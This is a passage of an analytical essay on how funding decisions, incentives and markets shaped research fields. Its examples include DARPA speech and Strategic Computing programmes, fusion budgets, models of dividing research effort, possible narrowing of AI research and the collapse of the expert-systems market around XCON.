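Harpy's designers stored every sentence it could accept as a path through a fixed network of sounds, and the program searched for the path that best matched the user's speech. This limited the combinatorial explosion, but users had to phrase each request, typically a search for documents, in a way the designers had foreseen. The targets allowed this restriction because they explicitly permitted an artificial grammar.

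Nobody had specified how restrictive the grammar could be. On average, Harpy had to choose from about 33 possible words at each point in a sentence. A system from the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman had to choose from nearly 200, and understood only 44% of its test sentences. Harpy got better results, but on an easier problem, so it is hard to say which team had made more progress.

DARPA did not fund the follow-up programme the researchers had hoped for. The historian Daniel Crevier reports that its officials felt misled, because they had wanted something like a system a pilot could talk to. Harpy was far from that and took more than a minute to process each second of speech on the computers of 1976, although the targets were set for a much faster future machine.

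The speech researchers had a good case that they had done what they promised. But their numerical targets did not measure what DARPA wanted to buy, so meeting them did not determine whether it would continue funding the work. DARPA resumed funding speech research in the 1980s, as part of a much larger programme.

### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason by logic and answer people in ordinary language. Feigenbaum, the expert-systems pioneer, led a campaign to present the project as a threat to the American economy. He called for a national effort on knowledge systems, on the scale of the space shuttle programme. DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and had spent about $1 billion on it by 1993.

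DARPA sold the Strategic Computing Initiative to Congress by promising specific military uses, such as an autonomous land vehicle. According to Communications of the ACM, the plan assumed that existing methods in vision, language and expert systems would be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved. By 1985 DARPA was funding 92 projects at 60 institutions. The projects were supposed to produce parts for the same machines, so a delay in one made it hard to use the success of another.

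No outside committee reviewed the initiative before DARPA changed direction. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the agency's computing office in 1987, made deep cuts in AI research. He wanted DARPA to fund technologies that were about to advance quickly, and didn't think AI was one of them. The agency also dropped the autonomous vehicle, even though the vehicle had met some of its early goals for following roads. Tighter budgets under President Reagan added to the pressure to cut. DARPA continued the initiative but shifted its emphasis from reasoning programs to fast numerical computing.

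Schwartz's judgement was defensible, since expert systems were about to lose their market. Yet DARPA's results were mixed. Speech recognition was going well, and the vehicle work at Carnegie Mellon contributed to later self-driving cars. A planning program that grew out of the initiative helped organise the transport of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA officials later claimed that this program had repaid the agency's whole investment in AI over 30 years. The sponsor's word is not enough to establish that, but the program was certainly useful.

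Unlike DARPA, Japan kept its project going for the planned ten years. It spent around 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million, and built parallel computers that were very fast at logical inference. By 1992, however, ordinary workstations were cheaper and improving quickly, and few companies had any use for a machine specialised in logic. The ministry gave the software away. Longer funding would therefore probably not have saved the main idea behind either project, but it might have saved the parts that were working, which Schwartz's broad cuts made harder to keep.

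### Fusion and the price of oil

American fusion research lost much of its funding even though there was no comparable doubt that the goal was worth reaching. A fusion reactor would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually in a gas so hot that magnetic fields must hold it in place. In 1976 the government's energy research agency published a plan estimating when each of five levels of funding would lead to a demonstration power plant.

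| Level of funding | Demonstration plant |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Moderately expanding | 2005 |
| Held constant | perhaps never |

The oil crises of the 1970s made the higher levels of funding seem possible. In 1980 Congress passed a law that called for doubling the magnetic fusion budget within seven years and building a demonstration plant by the end of the century, but it did not appropriate the money. The price of imported crude oil fell from about $37 a barrel in 1981 to $14 in 1986, and the Reagan administration wanted private industry to develop new energy sources. The annual budget for magnetic fusion peaked at around $470 million in 1984 and had fallen to about $230 million by 1997, a drop of roughly two-thirds after inflation.

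In February 1986, engineers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California finished the Mirror Fusion Test Facility, a $372 million fusion machine. The government closed it almost immediately, before anyone had run an experiment on it.

Cheap oil was a poor technical reason to give up on fusion, because a fusion plant would make electricity and American power companies burned little oil by the mid-1980s. Oil prices mattered because high prices had made energy research feel urgent. Budget deficits and a change of government came at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the fall in fusion funding was due to oil.

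The 1976 plan predicted that fusion would not produce a power plant at anything like the funding it went on to receive. Supporters of fusion often cite the plan as proof that the technology is late only because Congress didn't pay for it. But the plan's dates were forecasts by people asking for money, and the physics was also harder than they had hoped. The main American machine of the period, at Princeton, was supposed to produce as much fusion power as the heating power it took in. In 1994 it set a record of 10.7 megawatts, about a quarter of the heating power.

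Fusion later found other sponsors. By July 2025 the Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, counted $9.77 billion raised by 53 companies, including some government grants. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an MIT spin-off, raised another $863 million the next month, so the total was over $10 billion by 2026. No company had yet built a plant that sold electricity.

### What happens to researchers when the money stops

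Case histories can't show what a field would have achieved if its funding had continued. Economists have tried to estimate this by comparing researchers who lost funding with similar researchers who kept it.

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) used payroll and grant records from 22 American universities to study narrow federal programmes whose budgets suddenly fell by at least 40%. It compared people who depended on those programmes with other researchers, before and after the cuts. Those affected published less and were less likely to start a high-technology company. The lost papers tended to be more basic and more influential. They took out more patents, though, because some found money from companies, which often wanted to own the results. Counting only patents would therefore have made the cuts look good for research.

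Even a delay in funding can drive people out. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied laboratories with a single main grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of medical research. When a renewal came more than 30 days late, people in the laboratory became 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, a 40% increase. About half of those who dropped out of American employment seem to have left the country. Those who stayed in American jobs earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued, and students and junior staff suffered most.

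An older study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) seems to suggest the opposite. It compared scientists whose NIH applications had scored just well enough for a grant with those who had just missed one. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. The most likely reason is that many of the unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. They could do so because their rejection didn't reflect much on their field, and other funders were still interested in it. But when a sponsor leaves a whole field, everyone in it has to look for new money at the same time.

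The American government's grant terminations in 2025 will eventually be a much larger test. Liu, Kadakia and colleagues (2025) counted 694 NIH grants, worth $1.81 billion, that the agency ended between late February and early April. It ended many more later. The administration chose grants largely by topic, such as diversity or gender identity, or by university, rather than for slow progress. Patel and colleagues (2025) found that by mid-August the terminations had affected 383 clinical trials, about one in thirty of those the NIH was funding. More than 74,000 people had enrolled in the affected trials.

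These figures measure disruption, not lost discoveries, which take years to show up in publication records. Courts and settlements also restored many grants. The study of late renewals is probably the closest comparison for a laboratory that got its money back, and it suggests that some of the staff will already have left.

### Dependence on one or two payers

Machine translation had three sponsors, but they coordinated their support through a joint group and asked the ALPAC committee for a single report. If they had decided separately, at least one might have kept funding the long-term research that ALPAC recommended. The Texas project restarted in 1978 with money from Siemens, a German company that had its own use for translation and no need to follow an American committee's advice.

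British researchers had even less choice, because the Science Research Council was the main source of money for university science. Dependence on a single sponsor also gave individual officials great influence, because they didn't have to persuade a second sponsor. Flowers could choose the reviewer, and Schwartz could cut a national programme based on his own view of where computing was going.

Expensive equipment made researchers more dependent on funders. A mathematician can work on an unfashionable problem on a university salary, but Michie's group needed a large computer and Livermore's physicists needed a machine the size of a building. Smaller AI sites had less funding to lose, and SIGART kept growing through the 1970s.

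A single sponsor can also provide steady funding. Japan's project depended almost entirely on one ministry, but the ministry had committed to funding it for ten years. American fusion laboratories had to ask Congress for money every year, even though their machines took much longer than a year to build. Relying on one sponsor is therefore riskiest when the sponsor can withdraw its support before researchers have time to produce a result.

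## How researchers decide what to work on

A field can lose researchers even if no funder cuts its budget. Researchers choose problems partly by what will get them published, hired and promoted, and a field empties if most of them decide their prospects are better elsewhere. This was partly why so many left neural networks after 1969. Each researcher's decision to leave can be sensible, yet the community can end up worse off than if a few had stayed.

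### The rewards for safe and risky work

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tried to measure what researchers in biomedical chemistry gain by taking risks. The study, published in a sociology journal in 2015, used about 6.5 million abstracts from a medical research database and counted two chemicals as linked if they appeared in the same abstract. A safe project only repeats links already published. A riskier one links two known chemicals for the first time, and the riskiest introduces a new chemical.

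Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of published links between chemicals were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed over the period, even though there were 22 times as many untried links as known ones in 1983 and 188 times as many by 2008. Most untried links are surely worthless, but the number of good ones probably grew too.

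Risky papers received more citations on average. Multiplying that average by the chance of getting a publishable result gives the expected citations from a risky project. For a researcher who cares only about citations, the project is worth choosing if its chance of success is high enough for this figure to exceed the expected citations from a safer project.

| Project | Average citations | Success rate needed, relative to a safe project |
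| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats known links | 8.38 | – |
| Adds a new link | 11.00 | 76% |
| Adds a new chemical | 12.90 | 65% |

If safe projects succeed 80% of the time, for example, a project with a new chemical has to succeed 52% of the time to bring the same average reward. Foster and colleagues think the true rate is lower, which would make the safe project the better choice. They could not check this because they counted abstracts, and failed projects don't produce any.

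Some researchers take risks anyway, perhaps because they hope to win a major prize. The study found that winners of 137 prizes introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists did. But prizewinners may also have had more money and job security, so failure would have done them less harm.

*Stagnation and Scientific Incentives* (Bhattacharya and Packalen, 2020) argues that judging scientists by citations has made exploration less attractive. The paper divides the life of a successful idea into exploration, breakthrough and incremental advance. During exploration, few people work on the idea, so few can cite it. After the breakthrough, many more people work on it and cite each other. A minor paper on an established idea can therefore earn more citations than the early work that made the breakthrough possible.

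In 1967 biologists found bacteria living in a hot spring at Yellowstone National Park. In 1976 other scientists isolated the enzyme that these bacteria use to copy DNA. Neither discovery attracted much notice. In the 1980s laboratories used the enzyme, which survives heating, to automate the polymerase chain reaction, a method geneticists now use widely to make millions of copies of a piece of DNA.

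Bhattacharya and Packalen go further and blame these incentives, rather than a shortage of good ideas, for the slowdown in science. The Roots of Progress' *Stagnation, scientific incentives, and funding models* points out that the theory rests on historical anecdotes and needs more empirical testing. One of the anecdotes counts against the theory, because scientists explored CRISPR, the bacterial immune system behind today's gene editing, from 1987 to 2007, when universities were already focused on citations. Citations also can't explain much of the fall in research productivity in computer chips, since chip companies make their money by selling chips.

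The narrower claim, that citations draw people towards crowded topics, is easier to believe. *Academic Bubbles* (Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero, 2026) also suggests that citation credit may lead too many researchers to work in established fields.

### How a bandwagon forms

Researchers also prefer problems they can expect to finish. Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, describes how this preference changed cancer research. She interviewed American researchers and observed their laboratories until 1986, as many of them were adopting the theory that cancer starts when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes, or "oncogenes". The theory came with new methods for cutting, copying and transferring DNA.

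Fujimura calls a problem "doable" if a laboratory can assemble the money, staff, skills and materials to solve it and find an audience for the results. By 1982 a manual of step-by-step recipes for working with DNA was on sale. Laboratories could order enzymes and gene samples by post, and machines were starting to do work that had once needed exceptional skill. One researcher told her that the next steps were obvious: identify a protein, clone its gene, then sequence it. An immunology student switched to oncogenes after a professor said, "There's the funding, go for it."

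The National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. The 1983 figures may be too low because the category was new that year. But funding for a broader category, genetic manipulation in cancer research, also grew from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

Fujimura argues that by 1984 researchers were joining oncogene research mainly because so many others had. The earlier arrivals had created jobs, training and cheap materials, which made new projects easier to start. Other lines of research lost out because the total budget was barely growing. The funder, the National Cancer Institute, followed researchers in this case as much as it led them. Its director said that chemotherapy research had shrunk by about 30% in six years. He gave scientific reasons for that cut, but also said that some other work would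 have to go if oncogene research kept expanding.

A senior scientist complained to Fujimura that new professors avoided the hardest problems because they needed data quickly for their first grant application. The bandwagon had that drawback, but it was also productive. Research on cancer genes led to imatinib, a drug that from 2001 turned one deadly leukaemia into a disease most patients can live with. Meanwhile, the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York had shifted its emphasis from immunology to molecular biology. Drugs that help the immune system attack tumours became a major form of treatment after 2011, so immunology was worth some researchers' time too.

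### Why a community should split its effort

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains why a community should keep some people on the less promising approach. The first researchers to try a method add a lot to its chance of success, while the hundredth adds very little. Kitcher, a philosopher of science, writes the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it as

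p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where *p* is the chance of success with unlimited effort and *k* describes how quickly the method responds to more people. Suppose a hundred chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. Method A has a *p* of 0.6, method B has a *p* of 0.3, and *k* is 0.1 for both. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both work, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two.

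| Chemists on A | Chemists on B | Chance that someone finds the structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 60% |
| 68 | 32 | 88.7% |
| 53 | 47 | 89.4% |

If all the chemists choose the method that is more likely to work, they end up in the top row. The best number of chemists for method A is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k, or about 53, where *N* is the total number of chemists and p₁ and p₂ are the values of *p* for A and B. Although method A is twice as promising, it should get only slightly more than half of the chemists.

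The middle row shows what happens if the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. Suppose everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize. A chemist on a crowded method then gains by moving to a less crowded one, until the chance of success per person is about the same for both. Selfish chemists therefore do almost as well as a perfect planner and much better than chemists who back the best method.

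This fails if a method needs many people before it has a real chance of success. A chemist who switches alone then gains nothing, so everyone may stay on method A. Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory directors can help, because they can move a whole group at once.

Laudan distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it. Kitcher replies that a scientist who wants to find the truth would still normally pursue the theory most likely to be true. He argues that pursuing a less likely theory makes sense only because enough colleagues are already working on the favourite. Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, defended continental drift in the 1930s, when physicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent. Geology benefited from having a few people like him, even if the physicists had the better argument at the time. In the 1960s, most geologists came to accept that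 continents move.

Kitcher assumes that his chemists know the odds and how many colleagues are using each method, which he admits is an idealisation. His argument also depends on the prize going to the people who take up the neglected method. Bhattacharya and Packalen argue that most of the credit goes to those who work on an idea during its breakthrough, and little to those who explored it before. If they are right, an ambitious researcher has less reason to start early.

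### How shared results can end a good idea

Even a community that begins with two approaches can settle on one too soon. Zollman (2007) simulated researchers who choose between an established treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Each researcher uses the treatment that seems better, sees the results of some of the others, and updates their beliefs. If a run of bad luck persuades everyone to give up the new treatment, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. The simulated communities were more likely to find the better treatment when their members saw fewer of each other's results, but they took longer.

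Suppose a new method works 60% of the time, and researchers drop it if fewer than half of their trials succeed. Five groups run ten trials each. If they pool their 50 results, there is about a 5.7% chance that they see 24 or fewer successes and drop the method. If each group judges by its own ten trials, it has a 16.6% chance of seeing four or fewer successes and dropping it. Each group is therefore more likely to drop the method by mistake, but the chance that all five do so is 0.166 to the power 5, or about 0.013%, so at least one group is almost certain to keep working on it.

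Judging separately is safer, but there is a 60% chance that at least one group drops the good method. Separate groups are also slow to abandon bad methods. If the method works only 40% of the time, groups that pool their results have about a 10% chance of keeping it. If they judge separately, the chance that at least one group keeps it is about 90%.

One influential result can close a line of research, as happened with stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria caused them. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer reported finding none in stomach samples from more than a thousand patients, and most researchers lost interest. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that the bacteria were there, and they won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for linking them to ulcers.

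Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found two ways to keep a research community from settling on one option too early. Its members can share less information, or they can start with strong opinions that take a lot of evidence to change. Doing both works badly, because the disagreement may never end. The aim is to test both options properly before agreeing on one.

Later work showed that the benefit of sharing less shrinks quickly as the difference between the treatments grows. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with larger differences. With six researchers running 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of sharing less was only about 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the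 time, and it had effectively disappeared at 53%. The advantage was greater when researchers ran fewer trials, because small samples mislead more often. Similarly, in the example with five groups, if the new method works 80% of the time, the chance that pooled results lead the groups to drop it is below one in a million.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that telling scientists to communicate less is poor advice, because a community rarely knows whether its problem is difficult enough for this to help. They accept that a period of disagreement is useful, a finding that held across the different models. Funders could create such a period by paying a few groups to continue after a disappointing first result, while everyone still shares their data.

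### Large fields and dominant scientists

New ideas also have to attract attention, which seems harder in a large field. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a field published more papers per year, a growing share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields.

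Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who can't read everything fall back on the papers they know their colleagues have read. Many new ideas then compete for the little attention left, and none gets enough for others to develop it. This explanation fits the pattern, but there could be others. For example, large fields tend to be older, and an old field may have settled its main questions for good reasons. The study also found fewer disruptive papers in large fields, but it measured disruption with a citation index that has known problems.

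A dominant scientist can have a similar effect on a small field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the small fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive. After the deaths, the number of papers by the scientists' collaborators fell by about a fifth. Papers by people who had never worked with them rose by about 8%, which made up for the loss within about five years. These newcomers' papers cited different earlier work and were more likely than usual to become highly cited.

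The difference is probably due to the deaths, because the comparison fields were also losing and gaining people for ordinary reasons. Few of the scientists who died had controlled grants or journals, so most of them can't have kept newcomers out directly. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. However, newcomers were less likely to enter fields where the scientists' former collaborators controlled funding or journals. Age may play a part in other fields, since the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* describes a study of 12.5 million scholars that found their innovation narrowed over their careers. The 8% increase is modest. It suggests that leading scientists discourage some rival work, but not that a field can change only after they die.

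### Whether AI research has narrowed

AI research in 2026 has most of the features that encourage bandwagons. A student can download a trained language model and test a new idea on public benchmarks within weeks, much as a biologist in 1984 could order gene samples by post. The field is also very large. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, received 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020.

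Complaints about crowding predate today's language models. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) reports interviews with 12 researchers, one of whom compared the popularity of neural networks to finding a hammer and "hitting everything with it". In 2020 Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos looked for signs of crowding in a large collection of AI papers. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* reports that the variety of topics had stopped growing in the mid-2010s and that companies worked on a narrower range than universities did. The data end before ChatGPT, so they can't show how much other work language models have since displaced.

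More recently, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed the careers of more than 5,000 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet's success in 2012. Those who were slow to adopt the new kind of neural network fell behind in citations, and researchers with successful records were among the slowest to change. The ones who did best moved towards the new methods but kept some connection to their earlier work. These methods succeeded, and quickly adopting one that fails would have a different result, but a young researcher could still reasonably take the study as a reason to adopt the next new method quickly.

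Many researchers also had doubts about the approach that was attracting the most money. For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, AAAI surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. About three-quarters thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Some may have changed their minds as the models improved over the following year. Still, the survey suggests that researchers were joining the work on language models for reasons such as better tools, jobs and the chance of quick results, rather than a belief that it would lead all the way to general intelligence.

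Researchers have strong incentives to crowd into language models, but there is only weak evidence on how far AI research has narrowed. The extent of the narrowing also depends on what counts as a different topic. A group using a language model to prove theorems and a group using one to control a robot work on different problems with similar methods. In Kitcher's model, variety in methods protects a community if its favourite method fails. If language models turned out to have a basic limit, both groups would run into it.

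Some researchers have kept other approaches going. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company building systems that learn how the physical world behaves, instead of relying mainly on text. Like Kitcher's laboratory director, he can raise money and recruit a whole group for a less popular method. A doctoral student who shares his doubts can't, and still needs to publish before graduating.

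## The collapse of the expert systems market

Expert systems were the first product of AI research that companies bought in large numbers, so their developers came to depend on customers as well as funders and other researchers. By 1988 many of those customers had stopped buying, although the best-known expert system was still in daily use and apparently saving its owner millions of dollars a year.

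### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts, a set of rules and an inference engine. Each rule gives an action to take or a conclusion to draw under certain conditions. The inference engine is a program that compares the rules with the facts of a case and applies the ones that fit. The engine contains no knowledge of the subject, so the same engine can work with rules about blood infections or computer parts.

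Suppose a manufacturer wants to check its customers' orders for computers. It might start with three rules:

1. If a disk drive has no controller, add a controller for it to the order.
2. If a controller is not in a cabinet and some cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
3. If a controller is not in a cabinet and no cabinet has a free slot, add an empty cabinet to the order.

A customer orders a disk drive and a computer whose only cabinet is full. At first only rule 1 fits, so the engine adds a controller. Rule 3 now fits because there is nowhere to put the controller, so the engine adds a cabinet. Rule 2 then fits, and the engine puts the controller in the new cabinet. After that no rule fits, so the engine stops. The programmer did not have to specify the order of the steps.

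Exceptions need further rules. If some disk drives have two ports and need two controllers, the programmer can add a fourth rule for them. Rule 1 also fits these drives, so the engine needs a way to choose between the two rules. Engines commonly use the one with the more specific conditions.

The people who wrote the rules called themselves knowledge engineers. They interviewed specialists, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, they traced the rules responsible and asked the specialist what to change. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Edward Feigenbaum claimed a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a highly skilled professional.

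### XCON at Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let buyers of its computers choose from hundreds of parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Employees called technical editors checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled it. DEC had tried several times to automate this work with ordinary programs and failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon offered to build an expert system. DEC would not pay for it until he had shown that a prototype worked. He called the program R1, and DEC renamed it XCON.

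Much of what McDermott needed was not written down. In *R1* (1980), he reports that the specialists could reliably describe the main stages of the job but had no idea how much detailed knowledge they used. He got at the details by showing them XCON's output. When they found a mistake, the discussion usually gave him several new rules, most of them about related situations the specialist had not thought to mention. For two parts of the job, the specialists swore they had told him everything, but they were wrong.

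The prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott recalled in *The Formative Years* that he had guessed this was half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules, because handling the special cases took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Six specialists then checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, nearly all in finer details than the technical editors normally worked out.

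DEC began using XCON regularly in January 1980 and soon expected it to get at least 90% of orders right. But between May and December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly a fifth of the reports were misunderstandings and another fifth came from errors typing in the order, which still left many real mistakes. The 50 orders used to test XCON had been too few to include most of the unusual cases, a problem that early tests of self-driving cars also had.

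XCON did improve. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of course notes from Middlesex University, says that by 1986 the system had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, and puts the savings at $25 million a year. Haigh reports that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system. Neither source explains how the savings were calculated.

### Why upkeep grew with use

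| Date | Rules in XCON | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Ready for DEC's tests |
| April 1980 | 772 | In regular use |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Rewritten from scratch |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New functions and missing cases added |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Successor under development |

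In April 1980, XCON had 772 rules. McDermott had drawn 480 of them, about configuring computers, from the specialists. The other 292 held more general knowledge that XCON needed to use those rules. Accounts of XCON often leave out the 292 and give 480 as the number of rules in its first release.

Some of XCON's later rules were added because people found new uses for the program. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and XCON added whatever was missing, as its designers had intended. A factory manager complained that this made it less useful, because his staff assembled the parts they had while someone asked the customer about the rest. Handling this took 50 more rules. Another 100 dealt with customers' special requirements, 100 with arranging the cabinets on a customer's floor, and 100 with gaps that the problem reports had revealed.

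DEC also kept changing its products. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, and that the system was becoming harder to change. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year. If half of the 6,200 rules changed each year, DEC's staff had to change about 60 rules a week. At the same rate, they would have had to change about eight a week in 1980, when XCON had 850 rules.

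Each change probably also got harder. Editing rule 1 in the example requires knowing about the special rule for drives with two ports, since the engine chooses between them. With 850 rules, about 361,000 pairs could in principle affect each other, and with 6,200 rules, about 19 million could. XCON's designers grouped the rules by task, so most pairs never interacted, but a maintainer still had to find the ones that did. Adding rules one at a time also left the program tangled. When McDermott's team rewrote it in 1980, the new version used a third fewer rules and could do slightly more. DEC later designed a programming language, RIME, mainly to make XCON's successor easier to maintain.

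All this required trained people. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, DEC's first maintenance group, mostly engineers with no background in AI, needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. Polit thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC eventually set up its own training, a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. The group looking after XCON had 12 posts in 1980. By 1989, according to Haigh, 59 technical staff maintained all of DEC's internal expert systems.

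### Tool companies and Lisp machines

A "shell" is an expert system without its rules, leaving the inference engine and the tools for writing rules. Four American companies led the business of selling shells: Teknowledge, Inference Corporation, Carnegie Group (which McDermott co-founded) and IntelliCorp. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) gives about $1 billion as a typical estimate of investment in expert systems in 1985.

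Shells were a poor product because most of the cost of an expert system was in getting the rules, and customers who bought a shell still had to do that themselves. All four companies made losses and cut staff in 1987–88, but they survived for a time. A British firm bought Carnegie Group in 1998, Inference was sold the next year, and IntelliCorp lasted until 2019.

Many developers ran their shells on Lisp machines. Lisp was the main programming language of American AI research, but it was slow on ordinary computers. A Lisp program constantly checks what kind of data it is handling and reclaims memory it no longer needs. Former members of MIT's AI laboratory founded Symbolics and Lisp Machine Inc. to sell workstations whose processors did this work in hardware. Xerox and Texas Instruments also sold Lisp machines.

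Symbolics was the largest maker of Lisp machines. Its product sales fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. It lost more than $25 million in fiscal 1987 and went bankrupt in the 1990s. Lisp Machine Inc. went bankrupt in 1987. Texas Instruments lost money on AI and industrial automation that year, and set money aside after a large customer's bankruptcy. Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately* presumed that the customer was Lisp Machine Inc.

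Companies such as Sun Microsystems were selling general-purpose workstations to engineers of every kind. They could spread the cost of each new design over far more machines than Lisp machine makers could, and they benefited from every improvement in standard microprocessors. Sun launched its Sun-4 series in July 1987, and Dow Jones News Service's *Sun Microsystems Introduces Sun-4 Series Of Workstations* (1987) repeats the company's claim that the Sun-4 matched a large DEC computer, the VAX 8800, at a tenth of the price. That comparison did not involve Lisp machines, but programmers had also found ways to run Lisp well enough on ordinary processors, so fewer customers had a reason to pay for special ones.

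### The comparison with relational databases

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which companies began to sell at about the same time. Relational databases also started as a bold idea that many people thought impractical. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with close ties to universities turned the idea into products. Pioneers of both technologies won Turing Awards. Relational databases became standard equipment in large companies, and Oracle, which sells them, became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

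A relational database stores information in tables, for example with one row for each employee. Someone who wants a list of employees in Boston can write a short query without specifying how the software should find them. A programmer has to design the tables, but afterwards a clerk can add an employee by filling in a form. Haigh argues that the outcomes differed because most companies struggled to build the skills they needed to use expert systems. They had bought the software to replace scarce experts, but then had to hire specialists who were also scarce to maintain it.

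DEC's staffing supports him. XCON kept its part descriptions in a database, separate from its rules. McDermott reports that the people who maintained the database needed no special training, but those who changed the rules took about three months on average to become proficient in the programming language. Both groups worked on the same program for the same company, so bad management or an unsuitable problem can't easily explain the difference.

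Databases needed specialists too, and large companies employed many of them. But a database administrator could use the same skills at an airline or a bank, and universities could teach those skills to thousands of students, while rules about DEC's cabinets were useful only to DEC. Every large company also already had records to store in a database, whereas the buyer of an expert system shell often had to look for a problem that suited it. Two technologies are too few to completely separate the effect of transferable skills from the effect of existing demand.

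### Which explanation fits best

Cheaper computers explain the failure of the Lisp machine companies fairly well, though Symbolics was already losing money a year before the Sun-4 appeared. They don't explain why the software companies failed at the same time, since cheaper computers should have made expert systems affordable to more customers. Rewriting products for the new machines may have caused some of the software companies' losses, but a company with eager customers could have expected to earn that money back.

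The products were oversold. The industry memoir *AI memories* says that Teknowledge's usual demonstration was a wine adviser with about 40 rules, which it calls "stunningly trivial". A system that small needs hardly any maintenance, so prospective customers learned nothing from it about the main cost. XCON was a much better advertisement, but misleading in a different way. McDermott thought it succeeded partly by luck, because his team nearly began with DEC's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many parts as the ones they chose. He believed that if they had started there, DEC would never have adopted XCON.

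DEC was also unusually large. If each of the 59 maintenance staff cost $100,000 a year, upkeep came to about $6 million, well below the lower estimate of XCON's savings. A company whose expert system saved $500,000 a year would have spent all of that on five such people. Upkeep could therefore pay off for DEC and still ruin the market, because few other companies had as many complicated orders to spread the cost over.

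Senator gives more weight to technical limits. Expert systems were unreliable on cases at the edge of their knowledge, lacked common sense and could not learn. Some also automated only a small part of a job, such as medical diagnosis, which takes up little of a doctor's time. XCON had most of these faults and was still worth keeping. The main commercial effect of the faults was probably to add maintenance work, since an expert system could not learn about a new disk drive by itself and someone had to write the rules.

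How much upkeep an expert system needed depended on its subject. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, note that Dendral, an early system for working out the structure of chemicals, used knowledge that hardly changed. Its developers could therefore build that knowledge directly into the program. Companies wanted help with prices, products and regulations, which change all the time. Upkeep and the shortage of people who could do it seem the best explanation for the collapse of the software market. Overselling seems to be one reason so many companies discovered these problems at once.

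### What survived

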